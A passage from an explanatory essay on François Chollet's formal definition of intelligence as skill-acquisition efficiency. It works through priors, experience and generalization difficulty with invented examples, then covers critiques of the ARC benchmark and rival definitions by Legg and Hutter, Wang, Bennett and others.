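Only information relevant to the task counts as priors. An encyclopedia in a system's memory would give it no priors for a game if none of the contents helped with the game. P ranges from 0, for a system that starts with nothing useful, to 1, for a system that already has the whole solution.

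Chollet measures experience one training step at a time. At step t, the system is in state ISₜ and receives some data, consisting of a situation, a response and feedback. The experience from that step is the amount by which the data could reduce the information still missing from the solution. Adding up the steps gives

E = Σₜ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol).

Data adds no experience if it is irrelevant to the task or only repeats what the system already knows. But if the system fails to retain some information, that information counts as new the next time it appears. A slow learner can therefore accumulate experience greater than 1, meaning it has received more relevant information than the solution contains.

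This is why Chollet does not simply count training examples or hours of practice. Repetition adds to E only to the extent that the system still has something to learn from it. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of Dota 2 must have included a vast number of nearly identical moments. If the system had learned everything relevant from the first few, the rest would have added almost nothing to E.

### The full formula

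Chollet gives two versions of the formula. One considers the best skill a system could ever reach on each task. The other considers how efficiently it reaches the threshold θ, and he thinks this is usually more useful, because people normally want good enough performance for as few resources as possible. The second version is

"On the Measure of Intelligence" (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. It formalizes this as I = Avg over tasks T in the scope of { ω · θ · Σ_C [ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ] }, where θ is the skill threshold for a task, ω is the value placed on reaching that threshold, and Pr(C) is the probability of a training curriculum C that brings the system to it. GD is the generalization difficulty of the task given that curriculum, P is the system's relevant prior knowledge, and E is the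 relevant experience it gains in training. A system therefore scores higher if it reaches the same threshold with less prior knowledge and experience, or on tasks that require more generalization.

The fraction at the end is the core of the definition. Its numerator is how far the system had to go beyond its starting knowledge and training. Its denominator is the relevant information the system had from its builders and from training. A high value means that the system went far beyond what it had been given, using little relevant information.

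The rest of the formula combines results across curricula and tasks. Pr(C) is the probability of a particular curriculum, since training can go differently each time. The sum covers only the curricula that lead to a program that reaches the threshold, so a system that fails half the time loses credit for that half. Including the threshold θ gives credit for skill, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching that skill at that task. ω also lets the formula combine tasks whose scores use different scales. The formula then averages over all the tasks in the scope.

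Chollet's measure of intelligence is an average over tasks, so solving more tasks does not in itself raise the score. A narrow system could score highly if it were measured only on a few tasks that suit it. Chollet therefore says that a fair comparison requires measuring systems over the same scope of tasks, and he also recommends comparing systems with similar priors.

An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from an ordinary score. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a single task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Setting the value, the skill and the probability of the curriculum to 1 isolates the fraction.

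| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 100 bits, or 0.1 | 800 bits, or 0.8 |
| Experience (E) | 300 bits, or 0.3 | 100 bits, or 0.1 |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 600 bits, or 0.6 | 100 bits, or 0.1 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank the two systems equally, but A scores more than 13 times as high as B on Chollet's measure. B scores lower because its builders supplied most of the solution, which both increases the denominator and reduces the task's generalisation difficulty for B.

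If B's builders had supplied 700 of those bits through training examples instead of writing them into the program, B's priors would be 0.1 and its experience 0.8. Its score would still be about 0.11 if its generalization difficulty stayed at 0.1. So the formula counts built-in knowledge and training data equally, as Chollet intended.

Slow learning lowers the score too. If A had needed to see every lesson three times, its experience would have been 0.9 and its score 0.6. A score of 1.5 has no natural unit, and the scale has no fixed maximum or passing mark. The score is useful only for comparing systems on the same tasks.

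The formula leaves out computation, time, energy and the risks a system takes while it learns. Chollet says that these are legitimate kinds of efficiency, but in 2019 he thought that efficiency with information was the most useful kind for AI research. He has since broadened his view. Deep Learning with Python faults OpenAI's o3 model for using over $20,000 of computing per puzzle to get its best ARC-AGI result, although the 2019 formula would not have lowered its score for that. The newest ARC test uses another proxy for efficiency, the number of actions a system takes.

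### What Chollet wants from a benchmark

Nobody can run the formula on a real system, so its practical use is as a guide to designing tests. The textbook's advice is to fix the system's prior knowledge and experience as far as possible, and then measure its performance on tasks that its creators could not have anticipated. The 2019 paper gives more detailed guidelines:

- A benchmark should state what it is meant to predict, and its makers should check whether success on it goes with success on real tasks.
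- Its results should be reproducible. Different researchers who test the same system should reach the same conclusion, and chance should make little difference.
- Neither the system nor its developers should know the evaluation tasks in advance.
- It should measure broad ability rather than skill alone, and say how much generalization it demands.
- It should control how much experience systems can use. Developers should not be able to buy a better score with unlimited training data.
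- It should list all the priors it assumes.
- It should be fair to both people and machines, which means assuming only the priors that people have and requiring only as much practice as a person could do.

Chollet distinguishes three levels of generalization. Local generalization means handling the kinds of variation that developers expected, such as photographs of cats from new angles. Broad generalization means handling unexpected situations across one wide area of activity, and his examples include a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalization, which he attributes to humans, means adapting to entirely new kinds of situation with little or no new data. A benchmark that tests only local generalization should not be used to support claims about extreme generalization.

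The guidelines are easier to apply than the formula, but they are demanding. It would be hard for a test of mathematical or programming skill to satisfy the one about experience, because developers can generate almost unlimited training exercises. Chollet designed ARC with the guidelines in mind, but *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC's makers believe training on huge numbers of similar puzzles has weakened even the first two versions.

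Listing priors is difficult for a different reason. A designer can say which knowledge a puzzle requires, but cannot easily find out what a language model trained on much of the internet has already learned about the puzzle, and the model's developers may not know either. In the formula, P and GD both depend on that prior knowledge, so a tester who underestimates it will overestimate the model's intelligence.

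### What the definition leaves fixed

Chollet offers his definition as a useful target for research and a way of making comparisons, not as the only correct definition of intelligence, so it should be judged partly by what it leaves out. Other formal definitions already existed, including one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007.

In an ordinary benchmark, the system does not see the test items in advance. Under Chollet's definition, a system also gets little credit for solving the items if its builders already knew the rule that solves them. But the evaluator still chooses the goal, the representation and the problem.

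The task's scoring function sets the goal. The feedback may reveal so little that the system has to work out what earns a good score, but there is a right answer to discover. Chollet assumes that the system is trying to produce skilful programs, and he says explicitly that he does not model why. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, accordingly describes his definition as not depending on whether a system can set its own goals.

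The formalism also fixes the representation before the task begins. It assumes one set of possible situations and another of possible responses, and every skill program has to work within them. A system may discover without being told that some feature of a situation matters, but it cannot give a response outside the fixed set.

The evaluator decides which problems matter by choosing the scope of tasks and assigning each task a value. Chollet suggests that someone interested in human-like intelligence would place a high value on tasks that matter to people and none on tasks irrelevant to human life. This is a sensible way to make a measure usable, but it gives a system no credit for noticing that a task outside the scope was more important than the ones inside it.

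An evaluator could turn the failing shop from the earlier example into one of Chollet's tasks, for example by scoring profit after a year and allowing changes to prices, stock and opening hours. A system that knew almost nothing about shops and made this one profitable after a few weeks of practice would do very well on Chollet's formula. The evaluator would still have decided that the shop was worth saving, that profit was the measure of success, and that moving the entrance to the other street was not allowed.

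## Objections to the definition and the replies

Under Chollet's definition, what a system already knows about a task counts against it. This stops builders from getting a good score through built-in knowledge, but it also penalises anyone who has learned a lot over many years.

### The graduate and the veteran

A newly graduated doctor would score higher on the formula than one who has practised for thirty years, because the graduate still has to work some cases out. The veteran recognises almost every illness that comes into the clinic, so these tasks have a generalization difficulty of about zero for the veteran, whose score is therefore about zero too. A system that already knew how to do every task in the scope would score zero, below any beginner who managed to learn something.

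The veteran can still score lower than the graduate when the illness is new. Suppose the veteran starts with 70% of the information needed to diagnose it, gets 10% from the first patients and works out the other 20%. The graduate starts with 40%, gets 30% from the patients and works out the other 30%. With everything else in the formula set to 1, the veteran scores 0.2 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.25 and the graduate scores 0.3 / (0.4 + 0.3) ≈ 0.43. The veteran ranks lower despite needing only a third as much information from the patients.

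Critics reject the premise that intelligence consists only in acquiring skill. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that this definition strays too far from what people mean by "intelligence". Children learn faster than adults, so by this definition people would become less intelligent as they grew up.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, raise a problem for the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition, which ties intelligence to coping with too little knowledge and too few resources. They describe "Resilient Experts", which know so much and have so many backup methods that they never run short. A bee, for example, navigates by landmarks, the sun's position, polarised light and a record of its own movements. It rarely lacks what it needs to find its way, but Crosby and Shevlin would still call it intelligent.

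The veteran is a better counterexample than Chen's children. If children are born prepared to learn language, for instance, the formula counts that preparation as priors and gives them less credit for learning language quickly.

One reply to the objection that the definition departs from everyday use comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose criteria Chen uses to judge definitions. Carnap thought that a scientific concept should resemble the everyday one it replaces, but could differ considerably if it was more useful. For example, people once counted whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded them. Everyday use of "intelligent" also varies. Chen notes that people more often call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing a lot of facts.

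Chollet's concept helps measure how much of a performance came from the learner rather than from its starting knowledge. It is a poor predictor of who will cope better with something unfamiliar, since the veteran doctor learned the new illness more easily. Comparing systems with similar priors, as Chollet advises, removes much of the problem. Among doctors with the same training and years of practice, the formula would give higher scores to those who learn most from each case.

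Reporting skill and learning efficiency separately is clearer when priors differ. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats them as separate dimensions, so that a frozen language model can be intelligent within a domain even though it can no longer learn.

### Where priors end and experience begins

The formula also requires an evaluator to distinguish what a system started with from what it learned. This is difficult with a language model, which has been trained on a huge amount of text before anyone tests it.

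Suppose a model solves a new kind of puzzle whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Pretraining, its first round of training on text, supplied 700 of those bits, the puzzle's examples supplied 100, and the model had to work out the other 200. The score depends on how the evaluator treats the pretraining:

| Treatment of pretraining | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
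| Priors | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Experience | 0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Ignored | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |

The second row assumes that the model needed three exposures to each piece of information to retain it. Without that repetition, the first two rows would have the same score, because the formula adds priors to experience. Ignoring pretraining is the serious mistake, because it makes the model look 36 times as intelligent as it does in the first row.

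Chollet's formalism implies that a model's pretraining counts as priors, since the training phase begins when the system meets the task. For a fair comparison, an adult's childhood and schooling must then count as priors too, along with whatever evolution supplied. An evaluator could instead compare a newborn with an untrained network and count everything each learns afterward as experience. But it would be unfair to count everything a model has read as experience while counting only the puzzle's three examples for an adult.

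People easily overlook prior experience when judging how little data a learner needs. A programmer's *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* observes that someone who has played 100 first-person shooters will pick up the next one quickly, and offers this as evidence that people need little data and no incredible priors. But the first 100 games are priors for the 101st. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's 2025 claim that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" likewise depends on when one starts counting a learner's experience.

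*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) discusses language, which humans acquire orders of magnitude faster than chimpanzees do. This difference is less impressive if humans are born with a strong prior for language, and nobody knows how much evolution contributed to human language learning.

Chollet's practical answer is to use tasks that need only "core knowledge", which people are born with or develop soon after birth. Gurevich lists the core knowledge systems that psychologists have proposed: objects, actions, number, space and perhaps social partners. But a test-taker can still bring other knowledge to these tasks, so this answer works better for networks that learn from scratch, such as CompressARC, than for pretrained models.

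### A formula nobody can calculate

Much of Gurevich's critique, a dialogue with a former student called Quisani, concerns algorithmic complexity. No program can calculate this complexity in general, or even approximate it to within a fixed margin of error. The length of a working solution is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. But the formula uses ratios, and a ratio of two upper limits may be higher or lower than the true ratio.

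Gurevich also shows that changing the programming language can turn the same task from very easy to very hard under this definition. Suppose that in one language the shortest solution is 100 bits long, and only 1 bit is missing once the training solution is known. The generalization difficulty is then 1/100. If another language adds 1,000,000 bits to both lengths, the ratio becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1.

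Quisani replies that researchers could agree on a language with little built-in information. That would deal with the second problem but not the first. Gurevich concludes that the theory works best as inspiration and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it.

No published benchmark score is therefore a value of the formula. The argument linking scores to the formula is that if the tasks are new to the developers, and everyone gets the same few examples and shares the necessary priors, then differences in skill should mostly reflect differences in learning efficiency. The link weakens to the extent that these conditions aren't met.

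A score can also hide large differences in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. The survey presents this as support for Chollet's approach, but it analyzes cost, which the 2019 formula ignores, so the finding does not show how the formula would rank those systems.

The newest ARC test measures efficiency more directly by counting actions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency and expresses the hope that the test will allow the first formal comparison between humans and AI. But *ARC-AGI-3* explains that reasoning steps and calls to other software do not count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that typically used 23% fewer actions than the human baseline on the public levels it cleared.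 It did this partly by writing search programs in Python and carrying out whole paths at once. The action count leaves out that computation and any knowledge of similar games that the model or its developers already had.

Chollet says that passing the first ARC test indicates "non-zero fluid intelligence" but reveals rather little about how intelligent a system is (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is a sensible reading, since the score has no exact connection to the formula.

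### Making intelligence a target

A benchmark for learning efficiency gives people a reason to build systems for it, and Callum Hackett argues in *The biggest mistake in AI research* that this defeats the measure. He distinguishes a target, the property people care about, from a probe, an indirect measure correlated with it. IQ tests can work as probes because they look for responses that correlate with wider problem-solving ability, and nobody is supposed to engineer a person to pass them. The ARC Prize pays developers to build systems that score well, which exposes it to Goodhart's law.

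Hackett also argues that if developers know what kind of tasks to expect, they can prepare for them without building anything general. The alternative is to publish only a protocol for exchanging data, promise that an average person could do the tasks, and supply as much training data as a person would need. Hackett thinks this would be a robust test, but that no developer could reasonably build a system to pass it. ARC's organisers looked for a compromise, but Hackett doubts that one exists.

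The prizewinners are Hackett's main evidence. In 2024 a team called the ARChitects won with 53.5%. They trained a language model on synthetic puzzles, then trained it further on variants of each test puzzle. On the harder 2025 test, their method scored 16.5% and came second. The winning team, from NVIDIA, modified the method, improved and enlarged the synthetic data, and scored 24%. Hackett concludes that, by Chollet's definition, the 2025 winner was probably less intelligent than the 2024 winner.

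That may be true, but the amount of data is not enough to show it. Examples that repeat what a system already knows add nothing to its experience in Chollet's sense, and higher skill also raises the score under the formula.

The dilemma is also too stark. Students know the syllabus for an exam and practise on old papers, yet their marks are still some evidence of whether they understand the subject. A test's value depends on how far preparation can replace understanding, and the evidence from ARC is mixed. Developers had public puzzles to work with from 2019, but larger language models alone made little progress. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering, and ARC was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint this change. That report comes from ARC's makers, who are not neutral judges, but the test does seem to have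 remained informative for about five years while developers were targeting it.

Later events fit Hackett's argument better. ARC's makers blame training on similar puzzles for weakening the first two versions of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this training can run as a loop. A model generates new puzzles, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the successful reasoning, until the real test requires little adaptation.

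Even where Hackett is right, the argument is an objection to the scores, not to the definition. If tenants paid rent according to a thermometer reading, the landlord might hold a match under the bulb, but temperature would still be the right thing to measure. A developer who raised the true value of Chollet's formula over a wide range of tasks would have built a system that learned those tasks efficiently.

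Hackett objects more fundamentally that intelligent systems have their own goals, whereas training with rewards imposes someone else's. Hackett compares such training to breeding dogs that can learn tricks, and calls the result malleable rather than intelligent. But this objection replaces Chollet's idea of intelligence with another, and does not show that a system trained with rewards cannot learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently.

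### Who chooses the tasks

Chollet lets the evaluator choose the scope of tasks and the value of each, and critics say that this builds a human point of view into the measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that people learn language easily but struggle with abstract logic, so a test that gives more weight to language favors them. People would do badly on a test designed around a dolphin's life. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* finds the same bias in ARC, whose two-dimensional grids suit human eyes, and suggests that plain lists would be more natural. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a benchmark built around one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class.

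Chollet replies that intelligence is always relative to a scope, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. The programmer's notes contain a good test of this reply. If physical fitness meant average performance at a random position in the solar system, every human would have a fitness of zero, because nearly all those positions are in empty space. Such a measure avoids favouring human surroundings, but nobody could use it to tell which people are fitter than others.

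Some choice of scope is unavoidable, and a human scope makes sense for many purposes. *ARC-AGI-3* explicitly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A result on that scale supports a claim about learning human skills, but not the claim that a person is more intelligent than a dolphin in some absolute sense.

The evaluator also chooses the skill threshold, and that choice can determine the ranking. Chen objects that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning, and imagines one student who learns quickly but slows down after mastering 90% of a subject, and another who starts slowly but is faster from that point on. The first may be more efficient at reaching 80%, and the second at reaching 99%. The formula does not assume a constant rate, but an evaluator who reports only one threshold will hide this difference.

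### One number or many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any choice of tasks and weights could produce a meaningful single scale. They consider a system's intelligence more general if it can reach more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no single correct way to divide or weigh them. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

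Chollet's formula is open to this objection because it averages over tasks. Suppose system A scores 1.5 for learning languages and 0.2 for learning to navigate, while system B scores 0.4 and 1.0. If the evaluator values both tasks equally, A leads by 0.85 to 0.70. If the evaluator doubles the value of navigation, B leads by 1.20 to 0.95, even though neither system has changed.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect such uneven profiles to be normal in AI. They call this "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways people don't notice. Critics have taken this as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to image features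 that people cannot see. Humans also make perceptual errors when they see optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

Some argue that one bizarre failure does not refute a claim to general intelligence, and that a high score on an IQ test does not establish one. This seems right about isolated failures. But if a system repeatedly failed to learn new tasks across many domains, that could reasonably count against its generality, however strange its way of thinking.

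Gurevich also doubts that a single number could capture intelligence, but the dialogue includes the best evidence against his view, which is that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. The psychologist Richard Haier calls this correlation the most replicated finding in psychology, and it gives a single score some meaning for humans. Whether a single score is meaningful for AI systems is still an open question, because correlations between their benchmark scores may partly reflect shared formats. Gurevich also asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's model, and Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to.

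Physical fitness is again a helpful comparison. The programmer predicts in the notes that after a day's practice the basketball player LeBron James would be the better juggler of the two, and most people would agree without needing a formula. But an industrial robot can fit car windows faster than any human and cannot juggle at all, so it is hard to place on the same scale.

If one system learns every task in the scope more efficiently than another, any positive weights will rank it higher, so a single ranking is safe. If each system learns some tasks more efficiently than the other, an evaluator can report the results for each task and omit the average. Chollet could accept this and still define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

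## Rival definitions: performance, adaptation and generality

Chollet defines intelligence in terms of learning. Other researchers define it by what a system achieves, by how well it copes with too little knowledge, or by how many kinds of task it can do, and some would drop the word altogether. Two systems can rank in opposite orders under different definitions.

Broad and Quick are two imaginary AI systems. Broad writes code, translates between a hundred languages and answers medical questions, but needs 10,000 worked examples to learn a new kind of task. Quick can only solve puzzles made of coloured grids, but it learns the rule of each new puzzle from three examples.

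Under Chollet's formula, which of two systems ranks as more intelligent depends on the scope of tasks chosen. Suppose an evaluator tests two systems, Broad and Quick, on ten kinds of task that are new to both, one of which is grid puzzles. Broad slowly learns all ten and scores 0.2 on each. Quick scores 1.5 on the puzzles and 0 on everything else. Averaged over the ten kinds of task, Broad leads by 0.20 to 0.15. If the scope contains only grid puzzles, Quick leads by 1.5 to 0.2.

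### Reward across all environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, the environment repeatedly sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a dollar when it is right. Guessing one head earns the most if the coins are fair, but another guess may earn more if they are biased, so the agent has to learn from the results which guess is best.

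The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, and E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, including ones that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ), which Chollet writes as H, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about one in a million.

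The weighting comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers gives 58. Legg and Hutter give simple environments the most weight so that agents that look for simple patterns do well on average.

Legg and Hutter's definition adds up reward over the agent's whole life, so it avoids Chen's concern that reward-based definitions favour greedy agents, which take the largest immediate reward. In another of their environments, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and receive a larger one on the way down. Over each climb and slide, an agent that climbs receives about five times as much reward as one that rests.

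Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. The simple learner ranks higher because it gets at least some reward in almost every environment, while chess is only one environment and its complexity gives it a tiny weight. Broad would normally rank above Quick for the same reason. Broad's slowness lowers its score only by the reward it misses while it is learning.

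Legg and Hutter differ from Chollet mainly on whether it matters how a system gets its results. In response to Block's lookup machine, they say they do not care whether an agent is clever or "absurdly inefficient", as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a table storing the best possible agent's early actions can get arbitrarily close to the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure, though it would score almost nothing under Chollet's formula.

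The difference hardly matters for a table that complete, because it already holds a good response to every situation it will meet while the stakes are high. But it does matter for real systems, whose builders can store only some of the answers. Two such systems can perform equally well on a sample of environments and very differently on the next one, and Chollet's measure is meant to detect that difference.

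To use Legg and Hutter's measure, an evaluator would run an agent in many simulated environments and give more weight to results from simpler ones. Since no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity (K), Legg and Hutter suggest replacing it with a measure that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already does this for letter sequences. It rates "a, d, g, j" at a complexity of 9, and harder sequences at up to 14. Legg and Hutter criticize the test because the test-taker only predicts and never acts.

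### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter treat this as a minor problem, because switching to another general-purpose machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But their formula weights each environment by 2^-K, so a change of 20 bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by about a million.

Leike and Hutter show how much damage this can do:

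1. Take the agent that scores highest on the original machine, and note its first action.
2. Design an environment where that action leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first action leads to full reward for ever.
3. Choose a new machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight.

On the new machine, the agent that previously scored highest scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. A similar construction penalizes every departure from a chosen policy, so an agent that does nothing can score very close to the maximum. Quick could therefore score far above Broad on a suitable machine.

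Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One idea is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine with a short program, and vice versa. This moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. It also may not exclude the unnatural machines, since one that penalizes departures from a policy may need only about 10 extra bits to simulate an ordinary machine.

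Gurevich showed, by changing the programming language, that Chollet's formula has the same weakness as Legg and Hutter's, so Chollet cannot use that weakness as an objection to theirs. For either formula, evaluators can address the problem in practice by publishing the environments they used and the weights they chose. The result still depends on those choices, but everyone can see and dispute them, much as with an ordinary benchmark.

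### Performance crossed with breadth

Legg later co-wrote *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), which uses a grid instead of a formula. One axis measures performance, from "Emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, through "Competent", at least the level of the median skilled adult, to superhuman. The other axis separates narrow systems from general ones. Quick could reach a high level only as a narrow system, whereas Broad could reach one as a general system.

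According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the scheme classed leading language models as Emerging AGI, and no public system had reached Competent AGI. Those ratings date from the scheme's early years, and models have improved greatly since.

Fletcher and Khan welcome the scheme's separation of narrow superhuman systems from general ones, but point out that it does not specify which tasks should count or how to sample them. The tasks include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill, so Broad's slowness would count against it, but only as one weakness among many strengths.

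Chollet objects that developers can raise a model's performance by adding training data, and the grid does not show whether they have. This gap is serious for anyone who wants to know how a model will handle something new. It matters much less to a government that wants to know what a model could do next month, because a dangerous ability is just as dangerous if it came from training data.

### Whether anything can be general

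Both the formula and the grid assume that one system can be good at a very wide range of tasks. The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seem to rule this out because they show that all algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible optimisation problem. Similarly, of the two possible sequences of three coin tosses that begin with two heads, one ends in heads and the other in tails, so no rule for predicting the third toss beats any other.

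The theorems weight all problems equally, so they do not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which weights them unequally. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) give the more general answer that intelligence can help only in worlds with some regularities, because in a completely random world past experience does not help predict what will work. An algorithm can therefore beat others in worlds with regularities, in exchange for doing worse in worlds without them.

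Pfister and Jud acknowledge that this answer involves a trade-off. Building more assumptions about the world into a system makes it more efficient where they hold, but also makes it more likely that some of them are false elsewhere. For example, a robot designed on the assumption that objects keep their shape will learn quickly about furniture but will struggle to learn about smoke.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, see the theorems as a more serious problem. They argue that a system with finite energy cannot be good at infinitely many tasks, because the energy available for each task would shrink to nothing, and they reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible.

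Under Legg and Hutter's weights, a finite set of environments carries almost all of the score, so a system doesn't have to share its energy equally among all environments and can neglect the rest with little effect on its score. A scale can also be useful even if nothing ever reaches the top of it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that humans are general. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but writing a program that plays much better is not particularly difficult. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied to this line of argument in 2025. He said that brains are general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

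Both claims can be true, since one is about unlimited resources and the other about limited ones. Chollet already accepts that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. That position is coherent, though Goldfeder and colleagues call it a contradiction in terms, because generality comes in degrees. A general hospital is more general than an eye clinic even though it does not treat every illness.

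### Adapting with too little

Pei Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Chen explains that adaptation here refers more to effort than to outcome, so a system that makes the best use of what it has may be intelligent even if it fails. In a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers covering nine definitions, Wang's was the most popular, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing.

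To apply this definition, an evaluator would have to put a system in situations where it is short of both facts and time, and judge how well it used what it had. The definition provides no way to score this. It covers more than Chollet's formula, which accounts for scarce information but not for scarce time or computing power. Legg and Hutter would leave out all three, since they care about how well a machine works, not what it uses up.

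Quick seems well suited to scarcity because it needs only three examples, but it cannot adapt outside its puzzles. Broad, like Crosby and Shevlin's Resilient Experts, is seldom short of knowledge. Wang's definition does not specify which of these facts matters more.

Chen mainly objects that adaptation is too common to define intelligence. Tardigrades, for example, can survive freezing temperatures and high pressures, and few people would call them intelligent. Chen also cites the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai (2024), who note that bird migration is a successful adaptation to the environment but partly instinctive. Wang could reply, much as Chollet does about Deep Blue, that evolution did most of the adapting and the individual bird inherits the result.

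Pfister and Jud start from Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. They define an agent as more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve more diverse goals, in more diverse worlds, with less knowledge. Knowledge includes all the agent's information, true or false, and all its skills. Knowledge can replace intelligence when conditions are known in advance. For example, a driver can memorise the route or work it out from the road signs, but only the second method helps if the road is closed.

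Unlike Chollet's average, Pfister and Jud's definition gives direct credit for variety, which is also why they complain that the ARC puzzles are all of one kind. But they offer no way to measure the four quantities in their definition or weigh them against each other. Without weights, the definition can't rank a system that achieves more diverse goals in more diverse worlds against one that is more efficient and needs less knowledge.

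### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as the field's aim with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They define this as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they reject his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence. Systems that improve by playing against themselves can surpass people without imitating them, and measuring against humans may leave out useful tasks that no human can do.

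If AI is to be useful where people are weak, evaluators need some tests without a human baseline. But a baseline is useful because it shows that the task can be solved from the information provided. When a system fails a task that no person can do, the evaluator may not know whether the system or the task is at fault.

Speed is also ambiguous. Suppose one system learns a game in an hour by playing a million simulated matches on thousands of chips, and another learns it in two hours from ten matches. The first is faster, but the second would probably score far higher on Chollet's formula. Goldfeder and colleagues refer to speed "under realistic resource constraints", but do not say which resources to limit or by how much. A simple measure of speed also rewards the stored knowledge that Chollet's formula discounts, because a system that already knows a task needs no time to adapt to it.

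They also don't define what makes a task useful, though they suggest that economic value or social agreement might serve as the criterion. They treat this as a side issue, but the criterion determines which tasks are in the test. Quick adapts much faster than Broad on grid puzzles, but if the useful tasks are translation and medicine, Quick never adapts and Broad eventually does. Neither system would qualify as superhuman adaptable intelligence.

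### Pairs with no ranking

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, uses no weights. Under this definition, one system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and at least one more. A system that completes tasks 1, 2 and 3 ranks above one that completes only tasks 1 and 2. But if one system completes tasks 1 to 1,000 and another completes only task 1,001, the two cannot be ranked.

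Broad and Quick are such a pair. Broad can do thousands of things that Quick cannot, but Quick can learn a puzzle from three examples, which Broad cannot do. Bennett intends the comparison to cover how much data and energy a system needs, so learning the puzzle from three examples is a different task from learning it from 10,000.

Without weights, the rule will rarely rank two systems of different kinds, since each will usually manage something that the other does not. Bennett's standard for AGI is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Taken literally, the rule would fail a system that lacked even one of the scientist's abilities. But a scientist has to decide which experiments are worth doing, so this standard comes closer than the other definitions to open-ended adaptability.

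Bennett criticizes Chollet, and Legg and Hutter, for treating intelligence as a property of software. A program that succeeds can fail if the hardware that runs it or the environment that receives its actions changes. Bennett concludes that claims about the program alone are pointless. But an evaluator can keep the hardware and environment the same for every program and limit the claim to those conditions, as experimenters do in other fields.

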